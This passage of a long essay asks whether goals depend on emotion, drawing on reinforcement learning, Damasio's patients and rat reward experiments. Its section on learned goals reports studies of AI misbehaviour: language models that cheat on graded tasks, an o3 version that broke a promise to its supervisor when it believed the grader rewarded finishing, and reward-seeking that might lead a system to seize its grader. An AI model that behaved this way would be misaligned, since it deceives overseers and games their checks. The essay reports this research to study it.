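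The theorem assumes a finite number of states S, a finite number of actions A, episodes of a fixed length H, rewards between 0 and 1, and an environment that works the same way in both phases. The exploration takes about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in its dependence on S, A and ε.

An agent that doesn't know its goal in advance therefore has to explore more. The number of episodes needed grows with S, the number of states, when the agent knows its reward function from the beginning, and with S² when it has to be ready for any reward function. In a world of 1,000 states, that is on the order of 1,000 times as much exploration in the worst case. Specialising in one goal greatly reduces the learning required, but the theorem applies equally to any goal.

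The limit on the size of rewards also matters. Some states may be so hard to reach that no policy gets there more than once in a million attempts. The agent can safely ignore them if no reward exceeds 1. But if such a state could give a reward of a billion, the agent might have far too few records to plan for it.

Reward-free exploration still uses rewards while the agent explores. An agent that wanders at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant state, so the algorithm sets a temporary goal for each state at each step of the episode, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It learns a policy for each goal, follows the policies in random order, and records what happens. This is consistent with the claim that an agent needs a motivational mechanism, since it needs something to aim at even while it is only learning. But the temporary goals need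 not be among the ends it later pursues, because the planner uses only the records and the new reward function. The theorem covers an agent that finishes learning before it plans, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that had to keep learning would need lasting curiosity.

An environment with a short list of states is much simpler than a kitchen or a street. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the approach to environments too large to list state by state, provided they have a suitable linear structure. Since then, researchers have built agents that can take a new reward function after training and act on it immediately, which they call zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then produce approximately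 optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions without further learning or planning.

Many of these agents learn a successor measure, which records where a way of behaving, or policy, leads and gives less weight to later arrivals. In the corridor, always walking right from square 3 leads to square 4 with a weight of 1 and square 5 with a weight of 0.9. Always walking left leads to square 2 with a weight of 1 and square 1 with a weight of 0.9. These weights don't include rewards. To calculate what a policy is worth, the agent multiplies each square's weight by its reward and adds up the results. If only square 5 has a reward, and it is 1, walking right is worth 0.9 and walking left is worth 0. If square 4 also has a penalty of 1, the weights stay the same, but walking right is now worth −0.1 and the agent should go left.

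Larger systems compress the table and learn many policies in advance, each with its own numerical code. The user specifies a new task by assigning rewards to a sample of states, typically no more than 10,000 according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The system then finds the code that best fits those rewards. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that simple linear regression is enough for this, because the policy that goes with the code already exists. Until someone supplies the rewards, the system has policies for a vast range of goals but nothing that selects among them.

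Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, put a system like this into a real humanoid robot. They could give it a reward for moving at a certain speed, holding its wrists at a certain height, or sitting or crouching, and a single trained model produced each behaviour without retraining. When they added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, the robot walked backwards with its arms up.

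Some of the robot's ends were fixed during training. Li and colleagues penalised it for movements that could damage its joints, and rewarded it for moving like the people in a set of motion recordings. These preferences shaped every policy in its library, whatever task someone gave it later. The robot is therefore a working example of what the partial-content claim describes, an agent with some fixed drives and room for many other ends. But Li and colleagues added the drives to protect the hardware and get natural movement, so the robot doesn't show that an agent without those drives would be incompetent. They also report that what the robot can do depends on the motions in its training data.

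In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved a stricter limit on the kind of compression that Li and colleagues use. It can represent the successor measures exactly only if its codes have at least one dimension for every combination of state and action. The corridor, with five squares and two directions, would need ten dimensions, and a robot that moves continuously would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the system's estimates of value can be wrong by any amount for some reward functions, and larger neural networks do not remove the problem.

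So no finite agent of this type can pursue every possible goal well. This limits the orthogonality thesis in about the same way as Bostrom's concession about memory, and neither limit favours kind goals over pointless ones. Someone who wanted a goal that one system handled badly could train another system for it. The methods are also still improving. A simpler version of the technique by Zheng and colleagues performed 24% better on average across ten simulated control tasks.

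These experiments come close to the test that the content claim needs, because they change an agent's ends without changing its way of valuing. The agents pass the test over a wide range of goals, but most of these goals concern a body's position and movement, so Dung's question about complex real-world tasks remains open.

### When the learned goal differs from the reward

So far we have assumed that the agent's goal is whatever the reward function specifies. That is a safe assumption for an agent that consults the reward function when it plans, or that keeps learning from it. Many trained systems do neither. Their developers train them with rewards and then turn the learning off, after which the systems act on whatever the training produced.

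The corridor shows how the two can separate. Suppose we train an agent with the reward at square 5, stop the learning, and then remove the reward. The agent will keep walking to square 5 because its values no longer change. By Armstrong's test, which looks for similar outcomes from different starting points, reaching square 5 is still one of its goals. Or suppose the agent learned the rule "go right". In the original corridor, nobody could tell this rule from "go to square 5", but the difference would matter if we moved the reward to square 1 or built a branch into the corridor.

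*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a famous example of something like this happening to an agent in a video game. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right through the level instead. During training, running to the right also got it the coin.

An agent's goal can change during training even while the reward function stays the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left at random. Later it went straight for the top-left region, picking up the cheese on the way if it could, so its goal at that stage was more or less to be in the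 corner. In the last stage it went directly to the cheese wherever it was.

The reward function doesn't fully determine what a system learns to pursue. Another influence is which traits happen to accompany success. Suppose half of a language model's answers begin with a compliment, and 60% of these are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Even if the grader checks only for correctness, the answers with compliments would score higher on average. If training kept answers in proportion to their scores, the share with compliments would rise from 50% to 60% in a single round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this effect in a simple simulated learner. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it correlated with that quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared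 in the learner's behaviour couldn't spread.

What the system was like before reinforcement learning therefore matters too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a method from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning would change the behaviour of Beam, a language model. Knowing how common a behaviour was beforehand helped, but adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward function improved the predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models.

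The reward alone also doesn't determine how widely a learned tendency will apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (2026) reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations improved a model on 44 of 53 independent tests, and that training on health conversations alone also made it less inclined to cheat elsewhere. An experiment at Anthropic in August 2026, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, had a much narrower effect. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a model on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model habitually cheated on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tests unrelated to grading. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those tests too by telling it that a grader would score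 its answers and making the grader visible.

A system may also come to pursue reward itself. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. The coin agent was not a reward-seeker, since it could collect rewards without any concept of reward. A reward-seeker is hard to distinguish by its behavior from a model that shares its developers' goals, because the two act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

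To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on invented documents, one set implying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the other that it rewards honesty. Then they put both copies in a situation where the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two rates therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

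Højmark and colleagues expect more of this, because working out what the grader will reward works in nearly every training environment, whereas a habit like running to the right works in only a few. *Physics of RL* similarly predicts, from a toy mathematical model, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, very different training programmes might all produce systems that care about reward, which would look like support for a universal end.

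It would be limited support. The experiment measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and Højmark and colleagues say this can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The convergence would also come from a particular way of training, and agents built differently might not share it. A desire for reward might give a capable system a reason to take control of the grader, which is a serious worry, but even as a final goal it leaves most behaviour open. The late version of o3, for example, mostly kept its promise or mostly broke it depending on which documents it had read.

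## What is lost and what is kept when valuation is damaged

An engineer can replace the reward function of the agent in the corridor without changing anything else. Nobody can do that to a person, but strokes, tumours and degenerative diseases sometimes destroy part of someone's motivational system while sparing most of her knowledge. These injuries are the best-known evidence that intelligence depends on emotion. For each one, we can ask whether the person's final goals changed or only her ability to pursue them.

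### Elliot

Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes the most famous patient, under the name Elliot. He had a family and a good job in business when surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, along with tissue it had damaged. He lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes, with worse damage on the right.

Afterwards he did well on almost every test that Damasio gave him. His IQ was in the superior range, and he could hold three consonants in mind while counting backwards. In one test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner changes the rule without telling them. Patients with frontal damage often keep using the old rule, but Elliot had no trouble. He was also normal at making estimates that require combining bits of knowledge, such as how many giraffes there are in New York City. When Damasio and his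 student Paul Eslinger asked him about ethical dilemmas and financial decisions, he answered much as the people in the laboratory would have.

At work, Elliot couldn't keep to a schedule. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might stop to read one, carefully and intelligently, for the rest of the day. Or he might spend an afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. Damasio remarks that Elliot was in a way doing these small steps too well, while neglecting the job as a whole. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He started collecting junk. Against his friends' advice, he put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. Two marriages ended in divorce.

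Damasio had concentrated on Elliot's intellect and was slow to notice how little Elliot felt. Elliot described the ruin of his life so calmly that the stories upset Damasio more than they upset Elliot. After one session viewing pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio summed up his condition as "to know but not to feel". In another session, Elliot thought of many sensible things a person might do in a given situation, then added that he still wouldn't know what to do.

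Damasio compares him with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848. Gage is much weaker evidence, because writers have embellished his story. For example, *'Marcador somático' en clave evolutiva* (Suárez-Ruíz, Luisi and Manzini, 2025) repeats a version in which he lost his wife and children and spent his last years in a circus. No record shows that he ever married, and he later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which must have taken some planning.

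### How a somatic marker works

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposed that patients like Elliot have lost a kind of memory. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance, never gets it back, and feels sick when she realises this. On Damasio's account, her ventromedial cortex records a link between situations of this kind and that bodily state. The link is a means of bringing the feeling back, and doesn't contain the facts or the feeling itself.

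Years later, another charming acquaintance asks her for a loan. She recalls the relevant facts and imagines what might happen, and at nearly the same moment the link reactivates the old bodily state. It can do this in two ways. In the "body loop", her heart and stomach actually change and her brain registers the changes. In the "as if" loop, the brain regions that monitor the body adopt the pattern they would show if the body had changed, without involving the body itself. Damasio thought the body loop came first, both in evolution and in childhood, but that adults probably use the "as if" loop more often.

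The bodily pattern, real or simulated, is the somatic marker, and it marks the outcome she is imagining as bad. If she is conscious of it, it works as an alarm (or as an incentive, if the outcome is good). If she isn't, it can still bias her choice, for instance through the release of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Either way, she can reject some options at once and reason only about the rest.

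Without markers, Damasio writes, options and outcomes become "virtually equalized". The person has to reason through many pairs of options and outcomes, which is slow and may leave out what she has learned from experience. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes offering a patient with ventromedial damage two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

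Unlike the agent in the burning building, this man had reasons on both sides, but he seems to have lacked a quick way to add them up. Damasio described the problem in more than one way. Protevi's *Notes on Antonio Damasio, Descartes' Error* quotes Damasio's suggestion that Elliot's lack of feeling made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat", and also the alternative that the landscape kept shifting before Elliot could choose.

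### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot's problem first showed up in the laboratory with a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa devised and published in 1994. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money, draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, and is told to make as much profit as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance.

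| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, in a single loss | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, in frequent small losses | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, in rarer, larger losses | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who drew every card from decks A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan.

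Damasio reports that 44 healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage played the game. The healthy players tried all the decks, began to favour C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway. The patients kept drawing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Large rewards might have attracted them too strongly, or penalties might not have bothered them. The Iowa researchers therefore reversed the game, so that the penalties came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients behaved as before, which counts against both explanations.

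In 1996 the group added a measure of skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and gives a rough indication of arousal. Healthy players began to show a strong response in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck, and it grew as the game went on. The patients showed no such response before drawing, but they responded normally when they lost money.

Losing money therefore still seems to have mattered to these patients when it happened, but they didn't react beforehand to losses they could have foreseen. Damasio's markers play much the same role as a value function in reinforcement learning. On his account, the patients resemble an agent that still receives rewards and penalties but can't use what it has learned about where they come from.

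In a version published in 1997, the group interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They reported that healthy players chose well, and had warning responses, before they could say which decks were good. Some of the patients could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

### What the critics found

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they volunteered. The Iowa group had asked very open questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, in which they rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

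Maia and McClelland also changed the scoring, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The cards lie in a fixed order that puts the $100 decks ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that point is following the evidence.

Nearly all the students who chose well could identify one of the better decks and justify the choice with figures. More students could identify a good deck than drew from one. Apart from one student who seemed to be playing at random, only one ever chose well when neither set of her figures supported the choice, and she could explain it in words. Maia and McClelland argue that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain how healthy people play, though they don't claim to have ruled them out.

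The skin responses are also ambiguous, because the bad decks in the original game have more variable results than the good ones. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks were more variable. Players preferred those decks but had stronger skin responses before drawing from them. The response may therefore reflect uncertainty. The Iowa group suggested that it reflected a good feeling in one game and a bad feeling in the other. If so, neither a player nor an experimenter could work out which decks to avoid from skin conductance alone.

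Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. This is a reasonable reply, because even if healthy players know what they are doing, that doesn't explain why a patient who knows that a deck is bad keeps drawing from it.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, give an explanation of ventromedial patients' poor deck choices that doesn't require somatic markers. In the original card order, one of the bad decks pays $100 nine times before its first loss, of $1,250, so players have to reverse an early preference for it. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, the patients performed about as well as healthy people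 overall, as Maia and McClelland report.

These patients also have trouble with a much simpler task called reversal learning. They learn normally that one pattern wins points and another loses them, but when the experimenter swaps the two, they tend to keep choosing the old winner. In a 1994 study by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage in the same general area did this even though they could report the swap. Fellows and Farah found that this problem largely explained how their ventromedial patients played the card game. It did not explain the poor results of patients with dorsolateral damage, which is higher up and further out in the frontal lobes.

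If Fellows and Farah are right, the patients have trouble changing what they do when the facts change, rather than lacking a bodily warning about the future. They would be rather like an agent in the corridor that keeps walking to square 5 after someone has switched off its learning and moved the reward. That would count against Damasio's theory, but it wouldn't mean that the patients had stopped wanting to win. On both explanations, the problem is in what they have learned to expect, or in how those expectations affect their choices.

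Bodily feedback seems to play only a small part in valuation, at least in adults. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, studied people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that begins in middle age and cuts off the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and other automatic responses. The patients played the Iowa Gambling Task as well as healthy people did. They were also normal at recognising facial expressions and working out what others were thinking. They did worse on only one test, which involved attributing emotions.

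Damasio had allowed for a result like this. When the psychologist Barry Everitt asked him in 1996 whether interfering with the body's responses would change how people gambled, he said it should have relatively little effect, because adults mostly use the "as if" loop. Heims and colleagues suggest something similar, and also note that people who become ill late in life may rely on habits they formed when their bodies still responded normally, so the result doesn't show that a child could learn to choose well without those responses.

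The "as if" loop protects the theory from this evidence by loosening the definition of a marker. Damasio says that a marker need not involve the body and the person need not feel it. A marker with neither feature is a learned signal in the brain that an imagined outcome is good or bad. This is hard to distinguish from any other learned estimate of value, except that it uses the brain regions that represent the body. Dunn and Lawrence concluded in a critical review that the somatic marker hypothesis needs more empirical support to remain tenable.

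Later work on the ventromedial cortex has mostly treated it as part of a system for valuing things. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, reviews evidence that damage to it impairs learning based on value. Fellows and Farah (2007) gave 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people simple choices between pairs of things, with no risk and nothing to learn. Those with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more often, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People whose damage lay elsewhere in the frontal lobes were as consistent as the healthy group.

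This is fairly good evidence for the modest version of the mechanism claim, that an agent needs some kind of evaluation. People whose evaluation is slow, inconsistent or out of date manage their lives badly even if their knowledge and reasoning are good. The evidence is much weaker for the version that requires bodily or felt affect. Elliot lost both his feelings and his judgement, but his injury could have caused the two losses separately, and nobody has removed the feeling while leaving the evaluation intact. The version that requires emotions like ours has even less support, because none of these experiments isolates an emotion such as fear or affection.

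### When the drive to act fails

Elliot always had projects, but other brain injuries leave people doing almost nothing. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. Left alone, these patients could sit or lie for hours without doing anything or getting bored. They could usually do things when told to, and their intelligence was largely normal.

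In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues compared 13 such patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease. When participants were told how hard to squeeze a handgrip, the two groups did equally well. The experimenters then offered more money for squeezing harder, and varied the sum at stake from round to round. The people with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums. The patients with basal ganglia damage did not, although their skin conductance responded to the amount of money just as the other group's did.

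It seems these patients could still tell a large reward from a small one, and the difference still affected them, but it no longer affected how hard they tried. Their injury had apparently damaged mainly the part of the motivational system that turns a ranking of rewards into action. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they had acquired new final goals.

Experiments on mice show an even more extreme failure. In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had genetically altered so that their brains could not make dopamine. The pups developed fairly normally at first, but within a few weeks they hardly moved, stopped eating and drinking, and died with food beside them. A daily injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, got them to eat and kept them alive, though they stopped eating again whenever it wore off.

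Poor movement can't fully explain why the mice didn't eat. Mark Szczypka, Palmiter and colleagues later used a virus to restore dopamine production only in the caudate putamen, a part of the basal ganglia. The mice then ate ordinary food and built nests without injections, though their coordination did not fully recover.

The mice had not lost all their preferences either. Cannon and Palmiter (2003) offered them plain and sweetened water while they had no dopamine. The mice started drinking less often than normal mice, but they still preferred the sweet water. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues (2005) found that mice without dopamine could learn where to find food in a maze if caffeine got them moving, although the learning became clear only after an injection of L-DOPA.

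By Armstrong's test, these mice no longer wanted food, since they ended up fed only if someone intervened. In that respect they resemble the robot that never uses its "make paperclips" file. But when the drug restored their dopamine, they went for food and water as any mouse would, without having to learn what to want. Something in the brain must have continued to favour those outcomes while the mice did nothing to reach them.

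These cases illustrate the mechanism claim most clearly, because the animals and patients fail so completely at things they know how to do. But they don't support the content claim. When a drug restores the pursuit of food in a mouse whose ancestors all pursued food, we can't learn from that whether the same machinery could drive the pursuit of something else.

### When damage changes what people care about

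Some brain damage changes a person's ends. People with frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, often stop caring how their relatives feel, and many develop a craving for sweet food. In 2001 the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues searched the records of 72 patients for dramatic changes in what they called the self, such as a change of political or religious values or of taste in clothes. They found such changes in seven patients. In six of them, the disease had mainly affected the frontal lobe on the side that doesn't control language, usually the right. One woman who had worn designer clothes and loved French cooking took to cheap clothes, gaudy beads and fast food.

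The disease may have caused some of these changes by removing a restraint, without altering the person's preferences. The woman might always have liked fast food and simply stopped being embarrassed about it. But a parent's new indifference to her children is hard to explain this way. Caring about them was presumably one of her final goals, and the disease took it away.

Elliot may also have lost some of his ends. If he no longer minded losing his job, he had less reason to keep to a schedule, and some of his apparent incompetence may have been indifference. Someone could use this to support the partial-content claim, arguing that Elliot stopped caring about his own future and then failed at nearly everything that took longer than an afternoon, so an effective agent must care about its own future.

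A long project, however, requires only that the agent care about how the project turns out. A woman who wants her orchard to bear fruit after her death has to think decades ahead, but not about her own welfare. Likewise, an agent that makes paperclips has to give some weight to future paperclips. In the corridor, an agent with a discount factor of 0 would ignore everything beyond its next step, wherever the reward was. Indifference also probably doesn't explain most of what went wrong for Elliot. He kept starting businesses, which suggests that he still wanted to make money, and patients with similar damage still react when they lose money.

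Damage to the brain tissue that does the valuing can change what a person values, which shows that ends and machinery are less separate in a brain than in a computer program, where the reward function may be a few lines of code. But this doesn't favour the content claim. If anything, it is evidence that a human brain can support more than one set of ends. Dementia also makes people less capable, however, so these patients are poor examples of effective agents with unusual goals.

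### Where Damasio puts the ends

Damasio's theory also separates the markers from the preferences they serve. In the 1996 paper, Damasio distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: knowledge about the regulation of the body, some of it inborn; knowledge about facts; and knowledge of the links between the two. The markers depend on the links, which ventromedial patients can't use. These patients still startle at a loud noise. If the woman who lost her money had the same damage, she would still feel sick at the loss, but she couldn't use that reaction when considering the next loan.

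*Descartes' Error* traces the preferences themselves to older parts of the brain, mainly the brain stem and the hypothalamus. Circuits present from birth keep us breathing and eating, make us fight or run away, and drive us to have sex and look after our relatives. When blood sugar falls, for example, the hypothalamus detects the change, and the person feels hungry and looks for food. Damasio writes that such circuits give the organism a "basic set of preferences", which lets it class things as good or bad by their likely effect on its survival. In another passage, which Protevi quotes, he says these preferences "consider survival paramount" and always help to shape our plans.

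Experience then adds to the list. If something neutral occurs alongside something the brain already treats as good or bad, the brain may come to treat the neutral thing the same way, even if it has no bearing on survival. Damasio compares this to reflected glory and guilt by association. The markers can spread value only from something that already matters to the person. In a creature whose inborn circuits favoured different things, the same process would presumably spread different values.

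Damasio argues that reason needs emotion and also that our deepest preferences are about survival. He bases the first claim on the patients and the second on biology and evolution. He thinks it plausible that brains first evolved a way of marking things as good or bad for survival and later used it for other decisions. He also thinks human reasoning probably could not have developed without the mechanisms that regulate the body. That would explain why people have these preferences, but it doesn't show that every possible reasoner must have them, although Damasio's later work on machines with feelings comes closer to such a claim.

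Even in people, inherited preferences don't determine every action. Damasio points out that we can hold our breath under water or decide to go on a long fast. The urge to breathe or eat remains, but we can refuse to act on it, sometimes for the sake of something unrelated to survival. His picture of human beings is therefore closest to the partial-content claim. We can't learn from brain injuries whether another kind of agent would need those drives, because all these patients were born with them.

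## Experiments that redirect desire to new objects

Damasio's patients show what happens when valuation breaks down. Experimenters have to leave the valuation system working and direct it at a new object to find out whether it could serve other goals. Researchers have been doing this with rats since the 1950s.

### Electrical stimulation as a reward

A 2024 National Academy of Sciences memoir of the psychologist James Olds describes how he came across the effect. He had implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and let it wander around an open space. Now and then he pressed a button that delivered a quarter-second burst of current, and he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last one. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) reports that when Olds gave the current in a different place, the rat's preference moved there.

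Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and then none for 30 minutes, and the experimenters counted the half-minutes in which a rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, responded 75–92% of the time with the current on and 6–21% with it off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

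Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour to stimulate the most effective brain site. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. To test whether this might be a compulsion caused by being in a small box with a pedal, Olds made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. They learned it almost as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth, so they seem to have been running toward something they remembered. Well-fed rats also crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks to reach the current, and they tolerated far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate for food.

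The lever was clearly a means, because the rats largely stopped pressing it when it stopped delivering current. The current looks like a final goal that no rat had had before. But it may have reproduced part of what food or sex normally does in the brain. Olds found that hunger made rats press faster when the electrode was at some sites, and that male sex hormones did so at others. He concluded that the reward system has separate parts for different drives. If rats want food itself, the electrode gave them a new final goal. If they instead want the brain activity that food causes, food was always just a means to that activity, and the electrode is a more direct one.

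I don't think the lever-pressing can show which of these descriptions is right. On either one, a rat will work to exhaustion for something that does its body no good, which counts against the view that valuation must aim at survival. A defender of the content claim could fall back on the claim that every agent wants its own reward signal, but, as with the reward-seeking language models, that would leave most of the agent's behaviour undetermined.

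### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued for decades that behavior like that of these rats doesn't imply enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, use "liking" for the pleasure of getting a reward and "wanting" for the pull (technically, incentive salience) that the reward, or a cue for it, exerts on the animal. Someone who keeps eating stale crisps wants them in this sense without liking them much.

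Large, robust brain systems that use dopamine produce wanting, whereas smaller, more fragile systems that don't need dopamine produce liking. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) had already concluded, partly from a study of rats with depleted dopamine, that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning of what predicts it. The mice without dopamine that still preferred sweet water fit this conclusion.

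To measure liking, experimenters squirt a liquid into a rat's mouth and film its reaction. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something unpleasant. Experimenters measure wanting by what the rat approaches or works for. If wanting can occur without liking, an animal can pursue an end that gives it no pleasure, which would count against the version of the mechanism claim that requires felt affect. This evidence isn't decisive, because a tongue movement is only an indirect sign of pleasure, and a rat that wants something without liking it may still feel an urge.

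### A disgusting taste that becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers that popped out of the wall. One lever, with its own sound, appeared just before a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar, and the third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

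The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a condition the animals had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. Most of them also made the facial movements that go with liking, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Once their sodium was back to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the solution.

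A rat that learned only the way the agent in the corridor does would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt in its new condition and found it good. These rats behaved more like the robots that store what leads to what and work out the value of outcomes when someone supplies a reward function. But rats can't do this with everything they have learned. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that produced salt often didn't perform it when they first needed sodium, and started to only after tasting salt in that state.

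*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the underlying idea to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that the pull of a cue depends on the animal's current bodily state. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned it into a formula. In the form that suits the salt experiment, the pull of a cue is:

r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the value the rat has learned for the cue, γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes next, and κ (kappa) represents the state of the body and brain. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. For example, r might be −2, with nothing following the cue. If a sodium shortage raises κ to 20, its natural logarithm is about 3, and the pull of the lever becomes about +1, although r is still −2.

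If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too, but the rats kept ignoring it. So κ must rise specifically for salt. The formula describes how a need for sodium changes a cue's value, but the connection between lacking sodium and wanting salt must come from elsewhere, presumably evolution.

For this reason the experiment is weak evidence against the content claim. On the homeostatic theory, the rat's final goal is to keep its sodium near a set point. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models sodium appetite this way. On this theory, the rat's goal stayed the same while salt, which the lever signaled on both days, went from useless one day to useful the next.

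One could object that a rat knows nothing about sodium balance and simply wants the taste. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which sodium-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that they had once tasted mixed with salt, even when it no longer contained any. If a final goal is whatever the animal pursues for its own sake, the rats did acquire a new one overnight. But their inherited biology had prepared them to acquire it, as a defender of the content claim would expect.

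### The shock rod

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats desire something that rats do not need. They used a virus to make neurons light-sensitive in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, so that they could activate the neurons with a laser through an optic fibre. Control rats received a virus that did not have this effect.

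In the first experiment, rats could earn either sugar or cocaine, and the experimenters chose which one came with the laser for each rat. Control rats chose the two about equally often. Of the 11 rats with light-sensitive neurons, those that got the laser with sugar took sugar and ignored the cocaine, and those that got it with cocaine did the reverse. By the fourth day, they chose the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time.

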